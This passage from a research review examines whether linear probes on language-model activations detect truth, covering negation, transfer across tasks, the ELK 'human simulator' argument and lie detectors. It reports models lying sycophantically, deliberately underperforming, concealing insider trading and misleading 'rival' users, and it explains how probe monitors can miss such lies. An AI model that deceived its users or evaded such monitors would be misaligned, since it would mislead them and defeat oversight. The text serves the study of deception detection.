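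The trend across models is clear, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. Under the formula, a pass shows only that t_G is longer than t_P at the chosen layer. For the 8B models that layer was 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruct version, so passing on four of the six topics is unsurprising.

A model can also fail the test even though it has a direction that works for both polarities. The small Qwen model would fail badly, although its t_G separates negated statements well. The weight of the general direction relative to the one that ignores "not" seems to grow with capability. That relative weight still matters to anyone who can fit a probe only to affirmative statements.

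A model can represent the truth of negated statements even when its own answers about them are wrong. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models' answers with probes, both in base models and in the same models after the post-training that turns them into assistants. The probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models judged negated statements poorly because they did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed the answers.

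### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on other kinds of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above chance on both "and" and "or" statements, but "or" statements were clearly harder on three of the topics.

The same probes also transferred to question answering, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and five examples helped almost as much when three were wrong as when all were right. So the probes seem to respond to the answer at the end of the prompt rather than to the accuracy of the whole text. On MMLU, the probes fitted to simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes fitted to other MMLU questions, so a direction fitted to clean data can do better than one fitted to messier data from the target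 task.

Some of the tests involved answering questions about a passage in the prompt or summarizing an article. An answer on these tasks counts as correct if it agrees with the text, even if the text is factually wrong. Success on them shows that the probes work more broadly, but it also makes it less clear that the probes detect factual truth.

A practical test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model gave 20 answers to each question, and 55.3 per cent of all its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. Filtering with the probe therefore improved accuracy, but it kept about 65 per cent of the wrong answers as well as about 93 per cent of the correct ones.

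### What logical form can exclude

Negation alone cannot distinguish truth from its opposite. Suppose a feature counts every true statement as false and every false one as true. It still gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as the rule for "not" requires. But it breaks the rule for "and", which requires a compound to count as true only if both its parts do.

| A | B | A and B | Swapped A | Swapped B | Swapped "A and B" | Value required by the swapped parts |
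|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true | true | true |

The swapped feature breaks the rule for "and" in the two middle rows, where one part is true and the other false. It follows the rule for "or" instead. Compound statements could therefore, in principle, determine a probe's sign without labels, as Burns and colleagues suggested.

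A real test detects such errors only if it makes the right comparison. Suppose a probe's score for a two-part statement is the sum of the scores of its parts, with 1 for each true part and −1 for each false one. A true "and" statement scores 2 and a false one 0 or −2, so the AUROC is 1. A true "or" statement scores 0 or 2 and a false one −2, so the AUROC is again 1. Bao and colleagues report separate AUROCs for "and" and "or" statements, which would not reveal that this probe treats the two kinds the same.

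The difference appears when one part is true and the other is false. "Baghdad is in Iraq and Chicago is in Canada" is false and the same sentence with "or" is true, but this probe scores both zero, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. Bürger and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure when they report accuracy with a threshold from simpler statements. But the "and" and "or" statements in their datasets open with different words, which could shift the scores enough to hide the problem. It would be more convincing to directly compare "and" and "or" statements that each have one true and one false part, with wording as similar as possible.

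Logical combinations can also rule out some features that are much more like truth, such as what most people believe. Suppose Ann believes both A and B, Ben believes only A, and Carla believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only Ann believes "A and B". A probe for majority belief would therefore accept A and accept B but reject "A and B", even though a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are. This can happen only when people disagree about the claims, and the datasets in these studies consist mostly of uncontroversial claims.

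No such test can rule out a set of beliefs that is false but coherent. A character who believes that Baghdad is in China and Chicago is in Canada can still apply "not", "and" and "or" correctly, rejecting "Baghdad is not in China" and accepting "Baghdad is in China and Chicago is in Canada". In general, any assignment of true and false to a set of independent simple statements extends to all their combinations without contradiction, but only one of these assignments describes the actual world.

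This also holds for degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that even a check against all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but leave many others besides truth. The character's beliefs would pass that check too, if everything the character accepts is given a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0.

Labels on simple statements rule out the truth assignments that get those statements wrong. Logic then fixes the truth value of every combination of the labeled statements, but not of facts independent of them. The compound statements that Bao and colleagues used contained only facts covered by the fitting data. A probe for the beliefs of a logically consistent person who happened to be right about those facts would therefore have passed as easily as a probe for truth.

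## Where transfer breaks down across tasks

A probe that handles "not" and "and" can still fail when the task changes, for example from stating where a city is to solving a word problem. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. One group concludes that a model has a separate truth direction for each task. Another concludes that truth directions depend on the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the task. A third concludes that a model has both general and narrow truth directions.

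### Probes on a model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that different tasks have separate truth directions. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets: four of general questions (NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, the last two with a passage to read), one of biology questions (BioASQ) and two of maths word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the token that ends the answer, then tested it on the other six.

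In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but they lost a lot of accuracy on most other combinations, including those that paired a biology or maths dataset with one of the others. Results were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. They also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. These probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of the coordinates they used.

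Even a probe fitted to six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to the seventh itself. A more complex classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, partly because of the labels. A model may treat its best answer as true even when it is wrong, so a direction for the model's beliefs would hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe could do better by recognising hard questions. Long problems might predict errors in maths, and obscure names might predict them in trivia. Such cues would not transfer, and logistic regression would use them even in a model with a general truth direction.

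The transferred probes were still somewhat useful. Azizian and colleagues tested whether a cautious threshold could make them safe on a new task. They used conformal prediction, a calibration method meant to limit how often a probe accepts a wrong answer, with the limit set at 30 per cent and the probes calibrated on other tasks.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
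| Default | 34% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

The strictest method keeps accepted wrong answers well below the limit but rejects three quarters of the right ones, which is a poor result for practical purposes. Still, in every row the probes accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones, whereas a probe with no information about a new task would accept both at the same rate. On average, some of what the probes learned did transfer to tasks they were not trained on.

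### What the angle between two probes can show

The claim that the directions are orthogonal needs to be judged against a baseline, the cosine between two random directions. Activations in this Qwen model have 3,584 dimensions, so that cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore indicate considerable overlap, although two probes can overlap for reasons unrelated to truth.

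Two probes can also give similar scores when the cosine between their directions is low. Suppose an activation has three independent numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the other two with a variance of 0.01 each. One probe has the direction (1, 2, 0) and another has (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees. Yet both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first number, so the correlation between the scores is 1/1.04, or 0.96.

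Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, so that coordinates that hardly vary hardly count:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For a pair of datasets, it compares a probe fitted to one with a fresh probe fitted to the other. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine.

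Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's mean scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores, the formula used earlier for negated statements gives the AUROC from s. If the fresh probe separates the test data almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

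| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

But s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true/false labels. A fresh probe that separates the data almost perfectly is a stand-in for those labels, and fitting it requires them. The weighted cosine is therefore closer to a second measurement of transfer than to an explanation of it. The relationship is also not specific to truth. The fit was about as good for probes that classify the gender of a person in a text (R² = 0.98), and only slightly worse for a mixture of tasks such as judging sentiment and topic (0.94). R² fell to 0.79 when the fresh probes were computed by difference of means.

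The plain cosines in the seven-task study are thus weak evidence for separate geometries. The sparse probes have a similar weakness. If two coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one, and small chance differences in the data may determine which. Two probes could then share no coordinates and still transfer perfectly. A useful baseline would be the overlap between sparse probes fitted to different halves of the same dataset.

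Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe fitted to all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other in the sum. However, this result is just as compatible with a single shared truth direction, because adding seven copies of one direction gives the same direction, only longer.

None of these objections affects the transfer scores, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly. Their probes transferred poorly, but the angles do not establish why.

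### Layers, instructions and harder tasks

A probe can fail to transfer at one layer and succeed at another. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked false negated statements above true ones in the early layers, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might have concluded that the model represents true negated statements as false.

The choice of layer probably does not explain the failures in the seven-task study. Azizian and colleagues tried layers 21 and 28 of the Qwen model, and layer 21 is close to layer 19, which Ying and colleagues chose for good transfer in the same model.

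Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. The table shows what share of the variation in activations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the direction of a probe fitted to each task.

| Task | Example | Variance along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
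| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Both of two listed cities are in France | 3.3% |
| Counting in a list of five cities | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

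Probes for the first four tasks became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. On lists of more than two cities and on arithmetic, probes reached their best scores only in later layers. Adding a third city made the task harder, but adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. A list of two cities probably requires no counting, because the model can check each city separately, as it would for an "and" statement.

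At layer 25, the probe for single facts transferred well to negated facts and "and" statements but not to longer lists. Fitting a probe to a harder task did not help much. The probe for two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to five-city lists. The probe for one arithmetic operation averaged 0.96 on the three simplest fact tasks, but the probe for two operations scored below 0.65 on three-operation problems. The arithmetic probes transferred better to geography than to harder arithmetic. The maths datasets in the seven-task study may therefore have stood apart because they were difficult, rather than because they were about maths.

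How we should interpret a probe's failure on a hard task depends on whether the model has worked out the answer. When the prompt asked whether a three-operation sum was correct, even a newly trained probe scored only 0.59. There may have been almost no information about truth at the token it read.

The result for the five-city lists is harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues argue that since a fresh probe scores 0.82, the transfer cannot have failed because the model is unable to do the task. But a model could produce that score with only a rough sense of how many of the cities are German. The researchers did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would have helped settle the question. They also note that harder statements are longer, so length could account for some of the effect.

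Transfer also depends on the prompt. In most tests, the prompt was just a statement. In others, "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. On the simplest fact tasks, adding these instructions made the fitted directions almost orthogonal to those found without them. The plain cosine could exaggerate that change, but at some layers, probes fitted without instructions also did much worse on activations from prompts with instructions. Directions fitted with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

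Several controls narrow down the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Keeping the question but removing the word "Answer" gave directions close to those found without instructions. A prompt that said "Read the following sentence" and ended with "Answer:" did not produce the same pattern of transfer. The change therefore seems to require both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. The probe may be detecting the verdict that the model is about to write.

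Asking the question in the prompt also improved some transfers. The probe for two arithmetic operations had transferred only weakly to the simplest fact tasks, but its average AUROC there rose to 0.96 with instructions. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from the counting tasks. Without the prompt change, the weak transfer from arithmetic to facts might have looked like evidence for separate directions.

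### Lies that ordinary truth probes miss

Ying and colleagues found that probes for each of their five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four and to most of three existing tests of dishonesty. In those tests, the model lies in its own responses by playing a role, concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming. The probes did poorly on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

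One of these contains sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and maths questions from MMLU without any context, then repeated the questions with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case in which the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

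The model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe that detected only agreement would score at chance. Fresh probes fitted to this dataset had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations do distinguish the two cases.

Ying and colleagues also repeated the test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Every honest answer is then right and every sycophantic answer is wrong, so a probe for factual truth should separate them if the model still represents which answers are right. The results hardly changed. Bao and colleagues had found that probes fitted to simple statements transfer to MMLU answers in a smaller Llama model, so the multiple-choice format probably doesn't fully explain these results.

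Another possibility is that the user changed what the model believed. The model switched on only 8.5 per cent of questions, and less often when it was more confident, as a person would when weighing an expert's opinion against their own. If the model came to accept the user's answer, its reply was not a lie, and a probe for belief should count both halves of the pair as true, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. The high score of fresh probes does not rule this out, because they may detect something else, such as whether the user's answer differs from the one the model would have given.

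The other exception is the dataset in which the model pretends to be a dishonest person and true statements count as lies. The ordinary probes barely separated true from false statements there. Their AUROC was 0.55, and relabelling the statements by factual truth makes it 0.45, which is also close to chance.

Transfer was stronger the other way, though inverted. The probe fitted to this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Transfer need not be symmetrical, because each score depends on how one probe's direction lines up with the other dataset's differences and variation. Testing transfer only one way could therefore miss something that two tasks share.

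Post-training also affected how well probes transferred to sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models made from them. Probes fitted to ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat models. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

Two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on the size of the probe's weights, so the result depends partly on how they fitted the probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in the activations might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison does not show whether the change causes sycophancy, results from it, or merely accompanies it.

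### Why joint training is not a transfer test

Ying and colleagues next fitted one probe to all their datasets together. It did well on every one, including the two where the ordinary probes had failed. They take this to confirm that general truth directions exist and that the separate probes had missed them.

They are right to criticize the usual inference, because poor transfer between separate probes does not show that a model lacks a general truth direction. In the earlier example with truth and association, the model had a perfect truth direction even when the fitted probe was inverted.

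But the joint probe's success does not show that there is a general direction either, if "general" means that it would work on new domains. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so the probe was trained on every domain, though not on the test examples themselves. Suppose there are ten domains, each with its own coordinate, and no shared truth feature. In its own domain, a coordinate averages 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. In the other domains it averages zero. Its values vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

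A probe fitted to one domain uses only that domain's coordinate, while a joint probe adds up all ten. In any one domain, the joint probe's scores for true and false statements are 10 apart on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2.

| Probe | Its own domain or domains | A different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one domain | about 1 | 0.5 |
| Fitted to all ten domains | 0.99 | 0.5 |

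The joint probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on all ten domains but would be useless on an eleventh. Combining separate features could explain why the joint probe detects sycophantic lies when ordinary probes do not. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility when discussing why general directions steer the model poorly. The good transfer among their five kinds of truth is better evidence for something shared, because each probe was tested on kinds it was not trained on.

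A fairer test of a joint probe is to leave out a whole task during fitting. The seven-task study did this and found a substantial drop. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* used 41 training datasets instead of six and found about 70 per cent accuracy on new kinds of task, with better results as the variety of training data grew. This makes it hard to accept that more tasks don't help. However, the false answers in that paper came from sources such as rejected multiple-choice options rather than the model's own mistakes, so the labels may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

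In the same study, about two of the ten points that logistic regression gained came from adding other datasets of the same kind to the training data, and nearly eight came from adding examples of the test dataset itself. The largest gain from adding those examples was on the XSum news summaries, from 65.6 to 90.2 per cent. GPT-4 had written the false summaries, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. A joint probe can pick up such cues from every dataset it is trained on, and testing it on more examples from those datasets would not reveal that it had.

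### Narrow directions, erasure and steering

Ying and colleagues looked for general and narrow directions in the same model by repeatedly removing information from its activations. They fitted a probe to all the domains, projected its direction out of the activations, and fitted another probe to what remained. Repeating this gave them five orthogonal directions, all of which worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on insider trading.

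After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they fitted probes to single domains. Most of these probes still worked on their own domain but scored near chance on the others. The five general directions need not represent five different features, because many different planes can separate the same two clusters, as with Roger's series of CCS probes. The five directions also have the same weakness as the joint probe, since each was fitted to every domain.

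In a further experiment, Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE to erase the information linear probes use to predict one kind of truth. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance. New probes for the other kinds were still almost perfect on their own data, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. This suggests that some features are shared by certain domains but not by all. It also shows that a dataset can contain several directions good enough for a perfect score, so a probe may find one that doesn't transfer.

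Ying and colleagues also estimated how many features each group of domains shares. By their estimate, most of the shared structure belonged to groups of three to six domains. But their calculation favored shared features because it penalized the total number of features, and one feature shared by five domains counts once, while five separate features count five times. The result is therefore better evidence against a single universal direction, which the penalty would have favored even more, than against purely narrow directions.

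A narrow truth direction could also be a confound. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what it encodes, so any direction that separates true from false statements within one domain can qualify. In the number comparisons that Garg examined, a direction for phrases such as "than fifty" would qualify. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written statements could contain spurious features.

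Steering provides some evidence that the domain-specific directions are more than confounds. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7 per cent.

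The useful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may suffice for monitoring a model, but that reliable steering appears to require narrow ones.

The comparison favors the narrow directions, though, because the questions tested factual knowledge and many of the narrow directions came from datasets of facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered performance even more than the general one. A general direction fitted without the sycophantic lies might have done better. The effects were also small and depended on the model's existing confidence. They almost disappeared when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is when a truth direction would be most useful.

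## Impostor features that could transfer as well as truth

A probe could transfer to every dataset researchers try, including arithmetic and sycophantic lies, and still detect something other than truth. Any feature that matches truth on all the statements in those datasets would produce the same results.

### The agreement condition

Let t(x) be 1 if the statement x is true and 0 if it is false. Let f(x) be the value of some other feature, such as whether most people believe x. An AUROC depends only on the probe's scores and the labels. If f(x) = t(x) for every statement tested, replacing the truth labels with the values of f changes nothing, so:

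AUROC(scores, t) = AUROC(scores, f)

The same holds for accuracy and any other measure that depends only on scores and labels. It also holds for fitting, because a probe fitted to f on these statements is the same as one fitted to t. Adding a thousand more statements on which f and t agree therefore does not help exclude f. Negated statements helped exclude text probability because true negated statements tend to be improbable.

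If most people are wrong about only a few statements in a dataset, those statements can have little effect on an average score. Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, and most people are wrong about five of each. A probe that outputs exactly what most people believe has an AUROC of 0.99. So does a probe for truth that gives the wrong answer on a random 1 per cent of the statements. On the ten statements that most people get wrong, the first probe would get none right, while the second would probably get all ten. Researchers who have such statements should therefore report results on them separately.

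### Four candidates

Marks and Tegmark say they do not try to distinguish truth from being uncontroversial, widely believed, believed by educated people, or verifiable. This is because they deliberately chose easy statements, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, about which informed people rarely disagree.

Marks and Tegmark's dataset of general claims might have helped separate truth from common belief, because its claims are more varied. But human raters labeled the claims, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the raters agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed disputed claims, on which common belief and truth might have differed. If all the raters shared a misconception, the label would reflect it. Bao and colleagues, whose probes transferred to exam questions, also say that such probes may measure something other than truth, since pretraining consists largely of imitating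 human text.

The table compares four features that could pass many transfer tests.

| Feature | Respects "not" | Respects "and" | Survives a change of topic | Example of a difference from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is commonly believed | Yes, if most people have a view | Not always | Yes, where most people are right | "Sydney is the capital of Australia", if most people think so |
| What a well-informed person would say | Yes, if the person has a view | Not always, if the person is unsure | Yes, where informed people are right | "Foul air causes cholera", for many physicians in 1850 |
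| What a simulated character believes | Yes, if the character is consistent | Yes, if the character is consistent | Only to topics on which the character is right | "The Earth is flat", for a flat-earther |
| The answer the context calls for | Yes, unless it calls for the same answer every time | Only if it calls for true answers | Yes, if it still calls for true answers | "The flag is 0", when the flag is 1 and the model should mislead the listener |

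A single well-informed person can break the rule for "and", as majority belief did with Ann, Ben and Carla. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of two unrelated claims, A and B, would accept both, but would be only 49 per cent sure of "A and B" and would reject it. This would not show up with easy facts, because such a person is nearly certain of them.

It is especially hard to find statements that separate truth from what a well-informed person believes. Anyone who could correctly label as false a claim that all informed people accept today would be better informed than they are. Past mistakes only separate truth from what people believed at the time, because informed people today know the corrections.

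Simulated characters are a problem because there could be so many of them, and labels rule out only those who are wrong about a labelled fact. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a language model predict what people write. They expect these beliefs to satisfy any further consistency rules that researchers add to a method like CCS. Their experiments with Alice's opinion are only limited evidence for this, but the general argument does not depend on them.

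Some evidence suggests that models represent what a character would endorse separately from truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted a probe to separate what people in a past era believed from what they considered false. The probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to that of an ordinary truth probe. A large angle between two probes is weak evidence by itself, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

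The fourth feature depends on the instructions. In an ordinary context that calls for true answers, it agrees with truth completely. If the context calls for a false answer, a statement and its negation still get opposite values, but "and" behaves like "or", as with the swapped feature in the earlier table of truth values. If the context calls for "no" every time, a statement and its negation get the same value.

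### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known argument that training on easy questions may not produce honest answers to hard ones. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor within the system takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good.

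A complicated plan might involve tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake, and the footage would still look good. But the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the footage correctly. Researchers train a second output, the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can supply reliable answers for this training only in simple scenarios where people can see what happened.

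Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. To make the difference precise, they suppose that the predictor and the human judge each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether that point is inside the vault.

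The human simulator uses only the footage and the planned actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and it reports that prediction.

The following scenarios illustrate the difference. Both reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| Scenario | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber | yes | yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond in full view | no | no |
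| A robber visibly covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond and leaves no visible trace | no | yes |

People can label the first three scenarios correctly, and both reporters have the same loss on them. If people mislabel any training scenario, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce. They reject this training strategy because it could produce the human simulator, and they want a strategy that works even in the worst case.

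The argument also applies to transfer tests. A researcher could train the reporter on diamonds and test it on paintings, or train it on one building and test it on another. The human simulator would pass every test on which people judge correctly, so success even across a hundred buildings would be no evidence that the reporter reveals tampering people cannot see.

A linear probe, unlike a reporter, cannot carry out the human's reasoning itself, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents what a person would conclude. There is no obvious reason for the predictor in the vault to represent this, but there is for a language model, which learns from text that people wrote. The limits of a linear probe are therefore a weaker defence against human simulation in this literature.

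Because a human simulator ignores everything the predictor knows beyond the footage and the actions, one proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the footage, then answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without containing any more information about the diamond.

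### When truth and the prescribed answer are identical

The ally-and-rival game that Jayabahu used to train Gemma-2-9B satisfies the agreement condition exactly on ally trials. The prompt states the secret bit as the value of a flag. The user asks for the bit and gives a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes between trials, so the letter that the model is about to write is not enough to identify the bit. The table gives the game's prescribed answer for each user.

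| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two labels on the fitting data "perfect aliasing". Fitting to either label then gives the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any probe fitted to ally trials:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

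The final-layer average of 0.006 for truth over the three training runs is therefore an average of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

These scores suggest that the final-layer probes followed the answer instead of the truth. But probes fitted to ally trials at earlier layers of the same model ranked the rival trials perfectly by truth. In one run, the AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was 0.008 at layer 27.

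Two other models, based on Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to tell allies the truth but gave rivals the same value every time. Their final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In all these cases, truth and the prescribed answer were identical in the fitting data, so the labels cannot explain why some probes tracked truth and others tracked the prescribed answer.

One possible explanation is that the inverted probes detected the answer the model was about to give, which may differ from the answer the game prescribed. Gemma gave rivals the prescribed answer on every trial, so its results can't show which of the two the probes detected. The models that always told rivals the same value could help settle this, but Jayabahu does not report how well the probes predicted a model's actual answers when it made mistakes.

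Another experiment shows that success on ally trials reveals little about how well a probe detects truth on rival trials. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without extra training, 15 differently worded instructions to mislead rivals. One probe was fitted to trials with one of these wordings, and another to trials with a different wording. When tested on the first wording, both classified the held-out ally trials with 100 per cent accuracy, but on the same rival trials the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the second 0.986.

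The remedy is to fit the probe to ally and rival trials together. Then a probe cannot succeed by detecting the prescribed answer, even if it also detects whether the user is a rival. Its score would have to rise with the prescribed answer on ally trials and fall with it on rival trials, and a weighted sum of the two features cannot do both. Probes fitted this way had an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials in all three runs of the main experiment. The method resembles adding negated statements to affirmative ones, with the user's role in place of polarity.

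The mixed data also had roughly 700 examples instead of 350, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More importantly, the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of that number.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the value. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the flag is 1 if the first is shorter. Probes fitted to mixed trials of this version could also recover the value, but only in deeper layers. A probe fitted to mixed trials with a stated value transferred badly, with an AUROC as low as 0.282, so separating truth from the prescribed answer had not produced a probe that worked even on a closely related game.

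The same problem can arise when researchers fit lie detectors by instructing a model to be honest in half the examples and deceptive in the other half. The probe may detect the instruction or the lie. Where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, these two labels agree on a proportion of the examples equal to:

γ = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. Gemma-9B never lied under one standard honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so γ was 1 and no score could distinguish the labels on those examples. For Llama-8B the rates were 0.118 and 0.688, which gives a γ of about 0.785. At that γ, getting an expected 25 examples on which the labels disagree would require 25 / (1 − γ) examples, or about 117. At a γ of 0.99 it would require 2,500.

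### Lie detectors and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026, the same month as Jayabahu's paper), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built datasets to separate truth from several other features. They first had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict well-known facts. The characters were contemporary, such as a flat-earther, fictional, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, or historical, such as a medieval physician.

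Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 answers across all models. For example, the assistant said the 1969 Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist character said the government had faked it. The researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the character was clearly wrong.

In these data, every true answer comes after the assistant's prompt and every false one after a character's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had written them there. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and follows the prompt less closely, so a probe that detects likelihood or obedience to the prompt should do badly.

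Three smaller datasets set truth against one feature at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with examples of the model giving them. The wrong answer to the next question is then more likely than the right one in every pair.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
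- **Compliance.** The model must write its answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other examples require round brackets instead.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that the probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

| What the probe was fitted to | Characters, original prompts | Characters, same prompt | Against likelihood | Against character's belief | Against compliance |
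|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and translation statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
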